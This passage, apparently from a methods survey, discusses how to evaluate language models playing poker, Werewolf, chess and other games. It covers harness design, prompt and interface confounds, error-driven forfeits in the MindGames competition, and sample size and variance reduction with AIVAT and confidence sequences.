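A full history also gets long. If each hand takes 300 tokens (words or parts of words), the prompt reaches about 30,000 tokens by the end of a match, all of which the model must process at every decision. When a Werewolf history is too long for a model to read, Game Arena keeps only the latest 75%, dropping the earliest claims and votes.

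A summary of past play is much shorter than the full history, but its designer has to decide which of the opponent's habits matter, such as how often they fold to a bet. Ricci's harness combines several approaches by giving the model the current map, the results of the previous turn and up to 40 diplomatic messages, and the model has to infer the rest.

Withholding earlier hands makes each hand a separate test of the same policy. This simplifies the statistics but makes it impossible to test adaptation. Withholding them also removes a distraction, since *SAGE* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that irrelevant past hands caused most of the variation in a model's decisions in Leduc poker.

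### Stating the objective

If the prompt doesn't state the objective, a model might play cautiously to protect its chips or try to make the game entertaining. Game Arena's poker prompt, written with advice from professional players, instructs models to maximise their average winnings. Its Werewolf prompt puts the team's victory above the player's own survival. Omitting the objective makes sense mainly when studying which goals models adopt by default.

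Prompt writers can easily slip from stating an objective into giving advice. The same poker prompt includes instructions to start from equilibrium play and deviate to exploit the opponent's habits. Ricci intended to give only the rules, but the prompt also advised models to scout early with a drone and push tanks into enemy territory. Of the 1,221 units the models built, 576 were tanks and 251 were drones, and we can't tell how much the advice influenced these choices. Ricci discloses the problem and has removed the advice from the published prompt, but did not rerun the matches.

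Prompts also differ in whether they ask for reasoning. Game Arena requires it, while the prompt in *Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play* (2026) asks for a move without an explanation. Under the second prompt, a model that doesn't think separately before it answers has to choose a move without writing out any reasoning.

### Time and token limits

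Game Arena allows 60 minutes for each poker action, so the limit rarely constrains slow models. A short limit saves money and suits a test of play under time pressure, but it can also penalise a model for delays caused by a busy server. Gao and colleagues treat the number of simultaneous games as an experimental variable, because more calls fail under heavy load and the resulting fallbacks may hurt one team more than the other.

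Equal thinking budgets are difficult to arrange. Ricci set reasoning effort to "high" for all 15 models. Some models support this setting directly, but for the Claude models it was converted to a limit on thinking tokens, and for others it may have had no effect. Grok 4.3 averaged about 5,300 tokens per turn and Kimi 2.6 about 28,900, and neither won a match. Evaluators can at least publish token use alongside the scores, although companies count thinking tokens differently.

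### The model or the harness?

PokerSkill, a harness for two-player no-limit hold'em, shows how much a harness can contribute without extra training of the model. A program first classifies the situation by the cards on the board, the strength of the hand and the betting so far. It then gives the model the matching advice from a library written by experienced players, which covers about 60 betting patterns and 23 classes of hand. Finally, it narrows the options to reasonable actions, and the model picks one.

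Li and colleagues tested PokerSkill with three models against GTO Wizard's solver bot. The table gives the results in big blinds per 100 hands, with the margins they report.

| Model | Default prompt | With PokerSkill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 ± 2.5 | −5.7 ± 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 ± 2.8 | −8.7 ± 6.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 4.4 | −8.0 ± 2.9 |

PokerSkill cut the three models' losses by 49% to 61%. Each model improved by at least 7.5 big blinds per 100 hands, more than the 7.2 that separated the best and worst models under the default prompt. With PokerSkill, the models' results are so close that their order is uncertain.

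PokerSkill's tables for the first betting round give action frequencies that its designers took from their knowledge of equilibrium play, although it doesn't run a solver during a game. The results therefore measure a model combined with a good deal of expert knowledge. Li and colleagues report that the rules alone don't make a strong player, so the model contributes something.

SAGE goes further and shows the model a computed equilibrium policy for its current situation. It also gives the model an estimate of the opponent's style and, where available, suggestions about what the model may have overlooked in similar past games. Chen and colleagues tested SAGE in small versions of three games against six scripted or equilibrium-style opponents per game. They also tested some of its parts separately, so readers can see where the gains come from. The figures are average winnings per game.

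| Player | Leduc poker | Liar's Dice | Goofspiel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.778 | 0.217 | 1.444 |
| Solver bot alone | 0.914 | 0.367 | 1.081 |
| Model shown the equilibrium policy | 0.953 | 0.394 | 1.411 |
| Model with an estimate of the opponent's style | 0.928 | 0.200 | 2.050 |
| SAGE | 1.139 | 0.494 | 2.744 |

SAGE improved on the model alone by 46% in Leduc poker, 128% in Liar's Dice and 90% in Goofspiel. In Liar's Dice, however, replacing the language model with the solver bot would achieve more than half of that improvement. SAGE's lead there over the model that saw only the equilibrium policy is 0.10, which could be due to chance because each figure is based on only 360 games. In Goofspiel, the solver bot did worse than the model alone, so SAGE's gain must come from adapting to opponents.

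In 60 direct games of Leduc poker, SAGE lost an average of 2.97 per game to the model that saw only the equilibrium policy. The sample is small, but the size of the loss suggests that a harness tuned to exploit weak opponents may do badly against sounder ones.

Evaluators can measure what a model contributes by running it in a minimal harness and in the full one, then running the full harness with a simple rule in place of the model, such as always taking the first suggested action. The model's contribution within the full harness is the difference between its score there and the rule's score. Comparisons between models must use the same harness, but if the aim is to find the best possible agent, entrants should be free to build their own.

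### Bots written by models

A model can also write a program that plays in its place. In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues had models write poker bots and improve them in five stages, then ran six-player tournaments between the bots. Claude 4 Sonnet came first. The bots from the best models tended to play a balanced or aggressive style, while those from lower-ranked models were more defensive.

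One way to check whether a model that plays well also writes good bots is to have the bots play against the models that wrote them, as Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) did in *CATArena*. The table shows the bots' scores under standard rules for four of the models. Gomoku is a board game in which players try to get five stones in a row.

| Model | Gomoku | Chess | Bridge | Texas hold'em |
|---|---|---|---|---|
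| Claude 4 Sonnet | 100% | 88% | 45% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 13% | 100% | 0% |

In hold'em, none of the ten coding agents in the study produced a bot that won more than half the time against its model. Fu and colleagues suggest that psychological tactics are hard to put into code. But the bots were also simple, and most based their bets on little more than the strength of their hand. They had 3 seconds per move, while the models had 1,000. Luck also played a part, since DeepSeek's bot moved at random and still won 40% of the time. Some of the chess and Gomoku scores come from as few as four games.

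These results, all from 2025, are too rough to rank the models, but they suggest that writing a bot and playing directly are different skills. A written bot is easier to evaluate because its policy is explicit. In Kuhn or Leduc poker, a program can read off the bot's action probabilities and calculate its exploitability exactly.

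## Telling poor strategy from interface failure

An agent that makes an unusable move only 3% of the time sounds reliable. But the chance that it gets through a 50-move game without an error is 0.97⁵⁰, or about 22%, so it errs at least once in 78% of its games. What happens next depends on the harness. Suppose the agent would win 60% of its games if every reply were usable:

| Rule for an unusable reply | Games won |
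|---|---|
| The agent loses the game | 13% |
| One retry, which fails 3% of the time, then the agent loses | 57% |
| One retry, which fails half the time, then the agent loses | 28% |
| Random legal move, costing 4 points of winning chances each time | 54% |

Letting an agent retry a rejected move helps if it slips only occasionally, but not if it has lost track of the game and repeats its mistake. Models differ greatly in how often they recover. Chai, Peng and Xiong (2026), in *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game*, tested 12 models on endgames in Chinese chess, which has no hidden information. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other models recovered from at least 88% of their rejected moves. Mistral Large 3 and MiniMax M2.5 recovered from fewer than 5% when they had to remember the board.

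Opponents' unusable replies distort scores too. Suppose any unusable reply loses the game, the agent gives one on 1% of its moves and its opponent on 3%, and each makes up to 50 moves. Only 13% of games finish without an unusable reply, and the opponent gives the first one in 65%. Even if the agent wins only 30% of the games that finish normally, it wins 69% overall.

### The MindGames competition

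*MINDGAMES* (Wang, Thöni and colleagues, 2026) analysed a competition at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, in which 76 teams entered 944 agents. The agents played 29,571 games, of which 25,307 were on an open ladder and 4,264 were in a final stage, where teams could no longer change their agents and ratings were reset.

The competition used four games. One was Colonel Blotto with three battlefields. In a three-player prisoner's dilemma, players exchanged messages and then chose whether to cooperate with or betray each opponent. In Codenames, one member of each team gives one-word clues to help the other find the team's secret words. Secret Mafia is a six-player relative of Werewolf, with two mafia members against a doctor, a detective and two villagers. The rules for errors were different in each game:

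| Game | After an invalid action | Final-stage games with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | The program plays "cooperate" | 0% |
| Colonel Blotto | One retry, then the agent loses | 8.5% |
| Codenames | An illegal clue ends the game | 38.6% |
| Secret Mafia | One retry for a vote, then the player is out; the program corrects the doctor's and detective's errors | 50.3% |

The zero for the prisoner's dilemma doesn't mean that every reply was valid. An agent that wrote nonsense would simply have looked very trusting.

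To find out who was responsible for the errors, Wang and colleagues counted the games in which each agent made an error and the games in which another player did. They also counted how many games ended because of the agent's own error and how many ended because of another player's.

In the Colonel Blotto division for open-weight models with fewer than 9 billion parameters, team Odyssean's agent forfeited 77 of its 79 games, so its last place doesn't show whether its strategy was good or bad. Team Corleone's agent came fourth with 73 wins in 183 games, but 71 of those wins were by forfeit. It won only 2 of the 112 games that both players finished. The top three agents received six forfeits between them. Together with Corleone's 71, that makes 77, the same number that Odyssean forfeited, so nearly all of Corleone's wins evidently came from Odyssean's forfeits.

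In Secret Mafia, errors could decide a game before players had much information to reason from. The mafia wins once its members equal or outnumber the other players. It therefore wins if it kills one of the four others on the first night and another is removed for invalid votes the next day. Games that ended because of errors lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with a normal length of 8 to 12.

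The top-ranked agent in the small-model division, from team RLGaming, made errors in 4 of its 130 games. Other players made errors in 129 of those games, and their errors ended 61 of them. Wang and colleagues conclude that the Secret Mafia ranking mainly reflects how well agents survived other players' failures.

The top three agents won 73%, 64% and 46% of their games. Luck with opponents doesn't explain these differences, because other players made errors in about 99% of each agent's games, and those errors ended between 43% and 48% of the games. The agents' own reliability doesn't explain the differences either, since the third-place agent made no errors. The ranking may well reflect skill, but in games that often ended too early to test deduction.

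Much of the trouble seems to come from one agent, which made errors in 111 of its 132 games. The division's ranking lists only seven agents, and each game had six seats, so nearly every game must have included it. Removing that agent before the final might have made the results much easier to interpret.

Wang and colleagues suggest two warning signs: errors occur in more than about 30% of matches, and the median broken-off match ends before half its expected length. When both apply, they advise treating the ranking as a measure of robustness to others' failures. The thresholds are sensible, but they come from the same four games they are meant to classify. They also apply to a game as a whole, so they would have missed Corleone's forfeits in Colonel Blotto, where the overall error rate was low. Evaluators therefore also need to check each agent's record.

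### A frozen reference set

The organisers froze a set of strong entries with fairly low error rates to give future agents better opponents. The set, MG-Ref, has three agents for Colonel Blotto, the prisoner's dilemma and Codenames, and four for Secret Mafia. A new agent plays 198 games against them: 30 of Colonel Blotto, 36 each of the prisoner's dilemma and Codenames, and 96 of Secret Mafia.

The schedule rotates opponents, seats and roles, and fixed random seeds give every newcomer the same seating and roles. Only the newcomer's rating changes, so the reference agents serve as anchors. The results must include the four error counts alongside the rating, the total reward, and the win rate overall and in each role.

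This removes most of the forfeits in Colonel Blotto, where the three reference agents made no errors in 446 games. It works less well in Codenames, because one reference agent gave illegal clues in 17 of 69 games. The samples are also small. Thirty games of Colonel Blotto give a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. In Secret Mafia, only five different agents fill the six seats, but the organisers recommend more than 15 active agents for stable ratings.

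The reference agents are also small models from 2025, so the strongest current models may beat them too often for the set to rank those models. However, the team In2AI also entered its 8-billion-parameter model in the division without a size limit, where it came first over the three games other than Secret Mafia, ahead of agents based on GPT-5.

### The Werewolf belief audit

Even when an interface works almost perfectly, it can be hard to say why results changed. Gao and colleagues mainly tested whether agents do better when a program tells them how likely each player is to hold each role. They ran 1,080 games in their nine-player Werewolf harness under eight conditions, all with the same DeepSeek model.

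After each event, such as a vote or a claim, the program updates these estimates by adding w × d × c to their log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Here w is the weight of that type of event, d is the direction of the evidence (for or against a role), and c is the credibility of its source. The researchers chose the values by hand, so the estimates are only rough probabilities.

The good side (everyone except the werewolves) won 20.5% of 200 games without the estimates and 39.0% of 200 games with them. Both conditions used the same random seeds, so the results can be compared seed by seed. The good side won only with the estimates on 58 seeds and only without them on 21. An imbalance this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times.

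Server failures could also have caused a difference like this. If a call for the witch fails, the harness may skip her chance to save or poison someone, whereas the werewolves can still choose a victim when a call for one of them fails. The researchers therefore repeated the condition with estimates under heavy load, raising the concurrency setting from 4 to 32. No model calls failed at either setting. In the original 200 games with estimates, the harness used a fallback for only 28 of 11,724 decisions.

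Load failures therefore don't explain the main result. The good side won 30% of the 100 games under heavy load, lower than 39%, but samples of this size could easily differ that much by chance. This server handled the load in the test, but others may not.

Gao and colleagues nevertheless do not credit the content of the estimates. The good side won 25.3% of its games when only it saw the estimates and 31.3% when only the werewolves saw them. With 150 games per condition, the difference could be due to chance. But if the estimates helped whoever read them, showing them to the werewolves should have hurt the good side, and there is no sign that it did.

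The agents also picked the program's top suspect only about 21% of the time when both sides had the estimates. They may have used the estimates in less direct ways, but a prompt that pushed them to pick the top suspect didn't help. In 80 games per version, agreement rose from 25% to 28%, while the good side's win rate fell from 41% to 36%, well within the margin of error.

The comparison prompt is another possible explanation. It was written for agents with estimates and then had the estimates removed, which may have handicapped the agents that received it. Witches without estimates used poison in 29 games and hit a member of their own side in 22, while witches with estimates used it in 11 games and hit their own side in 4. Good information could produce this change, but so could a prompt that makes agents more cautious.

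The researchers propose a control, not yet run, that keeps the section with the estimates but shuffles them among the players. If the good side still wins about 39% of games, the section's presence matters rather than its content. They also propose a baseline prompt written from scratch without the section. Both controls would be useful for any harness that adds advice to the prompt.

### How much the prompt matters

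In *MEMO*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) had six models from 2025 or earlier play Kuhn poker with five versions of the prompt. All five gave the same rules, but each was written in a different style, presenting the game as a gladiator contest, a technical system, a spiritual journey, a game night with friends or a spy mission. The models' ranking changed considerably between prompts, and the winner of a pairing often changed too.

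Some models may have adjusted their play to the prompt, because the gladiator version demands ruthless tactics while the friendly one promises "no pressure", although the researchers call the two nearly equivalent. Luck must also explain some of the reshuffling, because each match lasted only three hands. In the study's main experiments, GPT-4o-mini's win rate varied widely over three runs with the same prompt, with a standard deviation of 44.9% of the mean. An evaluator who compares prompts should therefore run at least one of them twice to see how much the ranking changes by chance.

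Chess provides cleaner examples, although both players see the whole board. In *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025), models played against an opponent that chose its moves at random. By default, a model had separate commands to see the board, list the legal moves and make a move. The researchers then changed one part of the interface at a time and ran 30 games per version with two models at low reasoning effort. The scores below count a draw as half a win.

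| Interface | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Default, with three commands | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Board and legal moves in the prompt, only the move command | 71.7% | 96.7% |
| Board in compact chess notation | 63.3% | 95.0% |
| No access to legal moves | 36.7% | 86.7% |
| Earlier moves included | 75.0% | 76.7% |

o4-mini's lead ranges from less than 2 points to 50, depending on the interface. The smaller changes could be chance, but o4-mini's rise from 73.3% to 96.7% probably isn't. Removing access to legal moves appears to hurt one model and help the other, so no single interface is neutral for both.

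Poor scores in this benchmark often had little to do with chess. Among models without special reasoning training, 71.9% of games ended because the model failed to follow the instructions, and only 2.8% because the random player checkmated it. For reasoning models, instruction failures ended 24.4% of games. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

Chai and colleagues tested models in two settings. In one, models got an updated board after every move and could use commands to inspect it and try out lines of play. In the other, they saw the board only once. The average win rate was 4.15% in the first setting and 1.82% in the second, while the share of trials lost through invalid or missing commands rose from 2.7% to 27.6%. It may be a misreading to conclude from this that models can't keep track of a board they can't see.

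But the two settings also had different prompts, so the researchers ran a further test on positions that the two best models had already solved. GPT-5.5 won 39.7% of these trials with the full interface and 9.5% in the restricted setting. When the researchers kept the original prompt and removed only the updated boards and the extra commands, it still won 38.1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 48.3%, 20.0% and 41.7% in the same three conditions. Most of the apparent memory failure therefore came from the prompt and the feedback that went with it.

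Evaluators can't assume in advance which details of format are harmless. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) reports that when researchers trained models on chess, the notation for moves mattered a great deal, but it made little difference whether the prompt described the current position or listed the moves that had led to it.

### Other confounds and how to check for them

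| Confound | Symptom | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording | The ranking changes between prompts with the same rules | Use several neutral prompts and run one of them twice |
| Action order and labels | An agent favours one position or letter whatever the payoffs | Shuffle the order and labels at every decision |
| Decoding temperature | Results change when only this setting changes | Publish the setting and repeat some games at another |
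| Truncated history | Play gets worse or inconsistent once the harness starts cutting | Replay the same decisions with the full history |
| Unequal thinking budgets | Scores rise with the number of tokens used | Run each model at two or more budgets |
| Silent model updates | Answers to old prompts change from one date to another | Use dated model versions and repeat a fixed set of prompts |
| Leaked hidden state | An agent wins more than a best response could | Change only the hidden cards and compare the prompts |
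| Uneven opponent failures | One agent receives far more forfeits than others | Balance the pairings and report forfeits for each pair |

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found that models favoured particular action letters in repeated games where each player chooses A or B. This bias partly explained why the models chose worse actions than they could have. Shuffling the labels stops the bias from always favouring the same action, but the agent still loses points by following it. To measure the bias, an evaluator should also give the model the same decision with the labels swapped.

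Temperature matters most for agents that need to randomise, and a low setting can leave an agent repeating one action whatever the situation. But changing the temperature doesn't always change the score. In2AI entered versions of its model at several temperatures in MindGames. In Colonel Blotto, one version won 89% of 64 games at temperature 0.6 and 83% of 64 at 1.0, a difference that could easily be chance.

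A harness can affect play by adding information to the history as well as by cutting it. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025), models repeatedly chose routes through a network that other players could congest. Telling them how much they would have gained by choosing differently seemed to make them focus on routes that had worked well before.

Sobotka and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify an opponent's past actions from the internal states of Llama 3.1 70B. The first and most recent actions were the easiest to recover, and those in the middle were the hardest. This is a reason to be careful with harnesses that drop the oldest events first, because they may remove information that the model retains well. However, it doesn't prove that the first action influences the model's choices most.

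Kolasani and colleagues found that more reasoning effort raised scores by up to 20%, but OpenAI's models then ran out of time more often. The researchers excluded timed-out games from the results against the random player but counted them in the results against a chess engine. MindGames discarded such games, so an agent that often ran out of time could have a better record than it deserved. Evaluators should publish the number of timeouts even when they don't count them as losses.

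Companies can change a model without changing its name. An evaluator can detect this by saving a few dozen game situations and rerunning the model on them at regular intervals. If a model bluffed in 30% of 200 samples in June, its bluffing rate in 200 July samples should be within about 9 percentage points of that unless the model or the harness has changed. Mixing all the models' games in one schedule also helps, because a change in an opponent then affects all the models.

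A leak of hidden information can show up in the results alone. In Kuhn poker, a best response earns 0.333 chips per hand from the always-bet bot. An agent that could see the bot's card would call with the queen only against the jack and average 0.5. A long-run average clearly above 0.333 therefore points to a leak or a scoring error. A weaker leak may not raise winnings above 0.333, but it would still be detectable if the agent called more often with the queen when the bot held the jack than when it held the king.

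When opponents fail at different rates, counting only the games that finish without an error introduces another bias, because long games are more likely to contain one. If each move has a 3% chance of an error, 74% of 10-move games are error-free, but only 22% of 50-move games are. If half of all games are 10 moves long and half are 50, about 77% of the error-free games will be short, which inflates the win rate of an agent that wins quickly and loses long games. It is better to report results for all games alongside results for error-free games.

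### Sending a bot through the text interface

An evaluator can test much of a harness at once by letting a bot with a known policy play through the same text and parser as the language models. If the interface works, the bot's score will not change. None of the studies discussed here reports this control, so it is a proposal based on how harnesses work, not an established practice. With a solver bot for Kuhn poker, the test could go like this:

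1. Connect the bot directly to the game program and let it play 1,000 hands in both seats. Save the deals and the random numbers that the bot uses to choose its actions.
2. Replay the same deals, but have the harness write its usual prompt for each decision. A small program reads the card, the seat, the betting and the legal actions from that text and passes them to the bot.
3. Give the bot the same random numbers as before and put its chosen action into a realistic reply. Real replies from language models are best, because they discuss several actions before choosing one. Only the final line needs to change.
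4. Send the reply through the parser, the legality check and the game program.
5. Compare the two runs hand by hand.

The bot has the same policy and random numbers in both runs, so every action and result should match. A single difference reveals a fault, which makes this test much more sensitive than comparing average scores. The first mismatch also shows where to look. If the bot received the wrong card, the problem is in the prompt or the program that reads it. If it wrote "call" and the game recorded a fold, the problem is in the parser.

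The always-bet bot ignores its card, so it would pass even if every prompt gave the wrong card. A solver bot uses the card, the seat and the betting, and 1,000 hands should cover every situation its policy can reach. The evaluator can write prompts to test the situations it can't reach. A search bot with a time limit may choose different actions on each run, so its two scores will match only within sampling error.

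The same set-up can measure how much interface errors reduce a bot's winnings. The evaluator makes a chosen share of the bot's replies unreadable, lets the harness apply its fallback action, and compares the bot's winnings with those from a run with no altered replies. The bot's policy is the same in both runs, so none of the loss comes from poor strategy.

A language model with the same error rate may lose more or less than this, because its errors may cluster in difficult positions. To allow for that, the evaluator can make the bot's replies unreadable in the situations where the model's replies failed. The test can't show whether a model understands the prompt, because the program that reads the text for the bot is written to find each fact, while a model may overlook a card or misread a correctly stated rule.

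## Playing enough games to trust a difference

*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) puts the win rate of strong poker professionals at about 5 big blinds per 100 hands (BB/100). That is 0.05 big blinds per hand, but a player can win or lose 100 big blinds or more in a single hand. Results therefore reflect skill only after enough hands for most of the luck to average out.

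### The number of hands

The standard deviation σ measures how widely the results of single hands vary around their average. Over n independent hands, the average result has a standard error of σ/√n, and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction. To detect a difference of δ per hand, this margin must be no larger than δ:

1.96σ/√n = δ, so n = (1.96σ/δ)².

If σ is 10 big blinds and δ is 0.05, n is (19.6/0.05)² = 392², or about 154,000 hands. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many hands.

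A σ of 10 is probably too low for no-limit hold'em. In *AIVAT*, Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016) had a simple solver bot play a million hands against itself with a big blind of 2 chips. The standard deviation was 25.96 chips, or about 13 big blinds, which raises n to about 259,000 hands. Running models in the PokerSkill harness reportedly costs 7 to 30 cents per hand, so one match would cost $18,000 to $78,000.

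A real match shows that the formula is realistic. In 2015, four professionals played 80,000 hands against Claudico, then a top program, and won by more than 9 BB/100, a result that Burch and colleagues describe as on the edge of statistical significance. With σ = 13, the formula gives a margin of 9.0 BB/100 for a match of that length.

Even 259,000 hands may not be enough. If the true difference is exactly δ, the measured difference will fall below δ about half the time, so the evaluator has only an even chance of a significant result. An 80% chance requires replacing 1.96 with 2.8 in the formula, which doubles the number of hands. If the evaluator compares two models by their results against the same bot, both results contain error, so each model needs twice as many hands as the formula gives.

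### Swapped seats and duplicate deals

Swapping seats cancels the advantage of acting first or last. With duplicate deals, the players also swap cards, so each plays both sides of the same deal, which cancels part of the luck.

When two equilibrium players with α = 0 play Kuhn poker, a single hand has a variance (σ²) of 1.39, so the total for two separate deals has a variance of 2.77. If the two hands are a duplicate pair, the variance of the total falls by 84%, to 0.44. The remaining variance comes from the players' own random choices. For example, a first player who holds the queen against the king loses 2 chips by calling and 1 by folding, and the two players may choose differently when they hold the same card. Two always-bet bots make no random choices, so their results would cancel completely.

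In hold'em, less of the luck cancels because one different action can change the rest of the hand. If one player folds early and the other calls with the same cards, the later cards matter in only one of the two hands. Game Arena plays each sequence of 100 deals twice with the seats swapped, but its models also retain information from earlier hands. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues point out that this information and the models' impressions of their opponents differ between the two runs, so the situations become less alike as play continues.

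The published margins suggest that duplicates don't remove the need for a large sample. Each model played about 180,000 hands, which would give a margin of 6 BB/100 without duplicates if σ = 13. The actual margins ranged from 4 to 12 BB/100, and most were above 6. They would probably have been even wider without duplicates, because some of these models play very aggressively and so win and lose larger pots.

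The two halves of a duplicate must be played in separate sessions, because a model that remembered the first half would know its opponent's cards in the second.

### AIVAT: subtracting the luck

AIVAT (action-informed value assessment tool) estimates how lucky a player was in each hand and corrects the result. It needs a value function, which estimates how much the player will win from each situation. For every random event with known probabilities, AIVAT takes the average estimate across the possible outcomes, subtracts the estimate for the actual outcome, and adds the difference to the result.

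Suppose an agent plays Kuhn poker in the first seat against a solver bot. The agent gets the king and passes, the bot bluffs with the jack, and the agent calls and wins 2 chips. With guesses taken from equilibrium play with α = 0, the corrections are:

| Event | Average guess before | Guess after | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gets the king | −0.056 | 1.167 | −1.222 |
| The bot gets the jack | 1.167 | 1.333 | −0.167 |
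| The bot bluffs | 1.333 | 2.000 | −0.667 |

The corrections add up to −2.056, so the estimate for this hand is 2 − 2.056 = −0.056 chips. That is −1/18, the value of the game for the first player. The agent played the hand correctly, and the corrections removed its good luck. If it had folded the king instead, it would have lost 1 chip and the estimate would have been −3.056. The estimate would have fallen by exactly the 3 chips lost through the mistake, because AIVAT does not correct for the agent's own decisions.

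These corrections don't favour either player in the long run. The bot bluffs with the jack one time in three. The correction is −2/3 when it bluffs and 4/3 − 1 = +1/3 when it passes, so the average is 1/3 × (−2/3) + 2/3 × 1/3 = 0.

The average would be zero even if the guesses were absurd. If the value function put the agent's winnings at 10 chips after a bluff and 0 after a pass, the average guess would be 10/3. The corrections would be −20/3 and +10/3, which still average zero. Bad guesses therefore make the estimate noisier but not biased. In general, for an event with possible outcomes a, probabilities p(a) and guesses u(a), the correction is

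Σ p(a)u(a) − u(outcome that occurred).

The correction averages zero whatever the guesses are, provided that the probabilities are right and the evaluator fixed the guesses before the hand. The agent's unknown policy affects which events occur, but not the average correction for any of them.

The full method also averages over the cards the bot could have held. If the agent calls a bet with the queen, it wins 2 chips against the jack and loses 2 against the king. AIVAT replaces the actual result with the average of the two, weighted by how likely the bot was to bet with each card. The weights are 1/4 for the jack and 3/4 for the king, so the call counts as a loss of 1 chip. This is fair because the agent couldn't see the bot's card, so it would have acted the same way in both cases. The method's corrections use the same kind of average.

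Burch and colleagues compared AIVAT with two simpler methods in their million-hand test of no-limit hold'em. The last three columns show how many hands the formula requires for differences of three sizes.

| Method | σ, in big blinds | 5 BB/100 | 10 BB/100 | 20 BB/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips won | 13.0 | 259,000 | 65,000 | 16,200 |
| Corrections for the cards only (MIVAT) | 10.6 | 174,000 | 43,500 | 10,900 |
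| MIVAT, averaged over possible cards | 8.0 | 99,000 | 24,800 | 6,200 |
| AIVAT | 4.0 | 25,200 | 6,300 | 1,600 |

### What AIVAT needs

AIVAT requires complete records of every hand and the action probabilities of at least one player, including the probabilities for cards the player might have held but didn't. A solver bot can output all of these. Language models do not output their action probabilities, and estimating them by sampling would take far more computation than playing extra hands. In a match between two language models, AIVAT can therefore correct only for the cards, which makes it the same as MIVAT. This is a strong reason to test models against a solver bot, as Provost and colleagues do on a platform with AIVAT built in.

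The benefit also depends on how well the value function fits the players. In Leduc poker, Burch and colleagues took their value estimates from equilibrium play. When both players followed that equilibrium, knowing only one player's policy cut the standard deviation by 99.8%. The reduction was 75% when the opponent called or raised at random. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) likewise notes that better value estimates lower the variance, and that the technique worked even better for DeepStack.

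Evaluators should expect wider error margins for agents that play strangely. Provost and colleagues report an error of ±3 BB/100 for GPT-5.3 at its highest reasoning setting and ±25.6 BB/100 for the much older GPT-4, after each model played 5,000 hands against the same bot. Larger pots in GPT-4's games may explain part of the gap.

The most serious danger is choosing the value function after seeing the results. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) reanalyzed 10,000 hands that professionals had played against Pluribus, a program for six-player poker. They adjusted the value function's guesses to make the corrected results vary as little as possible. All 14 players then appeared to win more than 200 BB/100, which is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses. Other adjustments made Pluribus appear to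 have won or to have lost, with extremely high statistical significance both times. The original Pluribus analysis was sound, but the example shows why the value function must be fixed before the evaluation.

Kim and Sandholm also propose giving less weight to hands where the value function is uncertain. This weighting reduced the number of hands needed by up to 43%, but it may bias the estimate.

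### Stopping early

Evaluators who pay for every hand want to stop as soon as the result is clear, but each check of an ordinary 95% interval is another chance to mistake luck for a real difference. *AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) simulated 2,000 matches of up to 5,000 hands in which the true difference was zero. Checking the interval after every hand from the 30th on, and stopping when it first excluded zero, produced a false difference in 61% of the matches, typically after about 59 hands.

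AV-AIVAT combines AIVAT with a confidence sequence, a wider interval designed to contain the true average throughout the match with 95% probability. The evaluator can then check it at any time and stop whenever the result is clear enough. After t hands, its margin is

s × √[2(tρ² + 1)/(t²ρ²) × ln(√(tρ² + 1)/α)],

where s is the standard deviation of the results so far and α is 0.05. The evaluator chooses the constant ρ in advance, which determines the match length at which the interval works best.

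With σ = 4.05, the unrounded AIVAT figure from the table, and ρ chosen for a match of about 50,000 hands, the confidence sequence takes about 60,000 hands to reach a margin of 5 BB/100, compared with 25,200 for an interval that the evaluator checks only once. But if the true difference is 20 BB/100, the sequence will typically exclude zero after about 6,300 hands. Using a confidence sequence to stop early therefore saves money when the difference is large but costs more when it is small.

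Li and colleagues tested the method on 71,439 hands that 15 configurations of PokerSkill played against GTO Wizard's solver bot. AIVAT cut the variance by a factor of 54 in the median configuration. With a confidence sequence, uncorrected results needed 74 times as many hands as corrected ones to reach a margin of 1 big blind per hand. That comparison is less useful than it sounds because this margin, equal to 100 BB/100, is 20 times too wide to detect a professional's usual advantage.

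The 95% guarantee is also only approximate, because it relies on the match being long. In two tests on corrected hold'em results with no true difference, the method found one about 10% and 12% of the time, instead of 5%. This may be because large corrected results are rare, which could make s too small early in a match.

Li and colleagues also use an exact version, which requires a proven limit B on the size of any corrected result. After t hands, its margin is always at least 4B × ln(2/α)/t. If B is 200 big blinds, a margin of 1 big blind takes at least 2,951 hands, however little the results vary. Because of this minimum, AIVAT reduced the number of hands needed in the hold'em data by only about 27%. That figure is provisional because the players' stacks limit the uncorrected results to 200 big blinds, but nobody has proved a limit for the corrected ones. For Leduc poker, the researchers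 proved a limit of 117 chips.

The value function can keep learning during a match if its guesses for each hand use only earlier hands. This restriction avoids the problem Kim and Sandholm found. In a Leduc test, a value function that learned this way needed 2,280 hands to reach a margin of 0.1 chips, compared with 3,078 for one that never changed and 1,786 for one given the opponent's policy from the start.

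### Hands in the same episode

The calculations so far assume that hands are independent, which is not true if a model can read the earlier hands of a 100-hand episode. A model that wrongly decides in hand 10 that its opponent never bluffs may fold too often in the next 90, so the results of those hands partly reflect the same mistake.

Even weak dependence between hands in the same episode matters. If the results of any two hands in an episode of m hands have a correlation of r, the variance of the average is 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be for independent hands. With m = 100 and r = 0.01, the factor is 1.99, so 20,000 hands provide as much information as about 10,000 independent ones.

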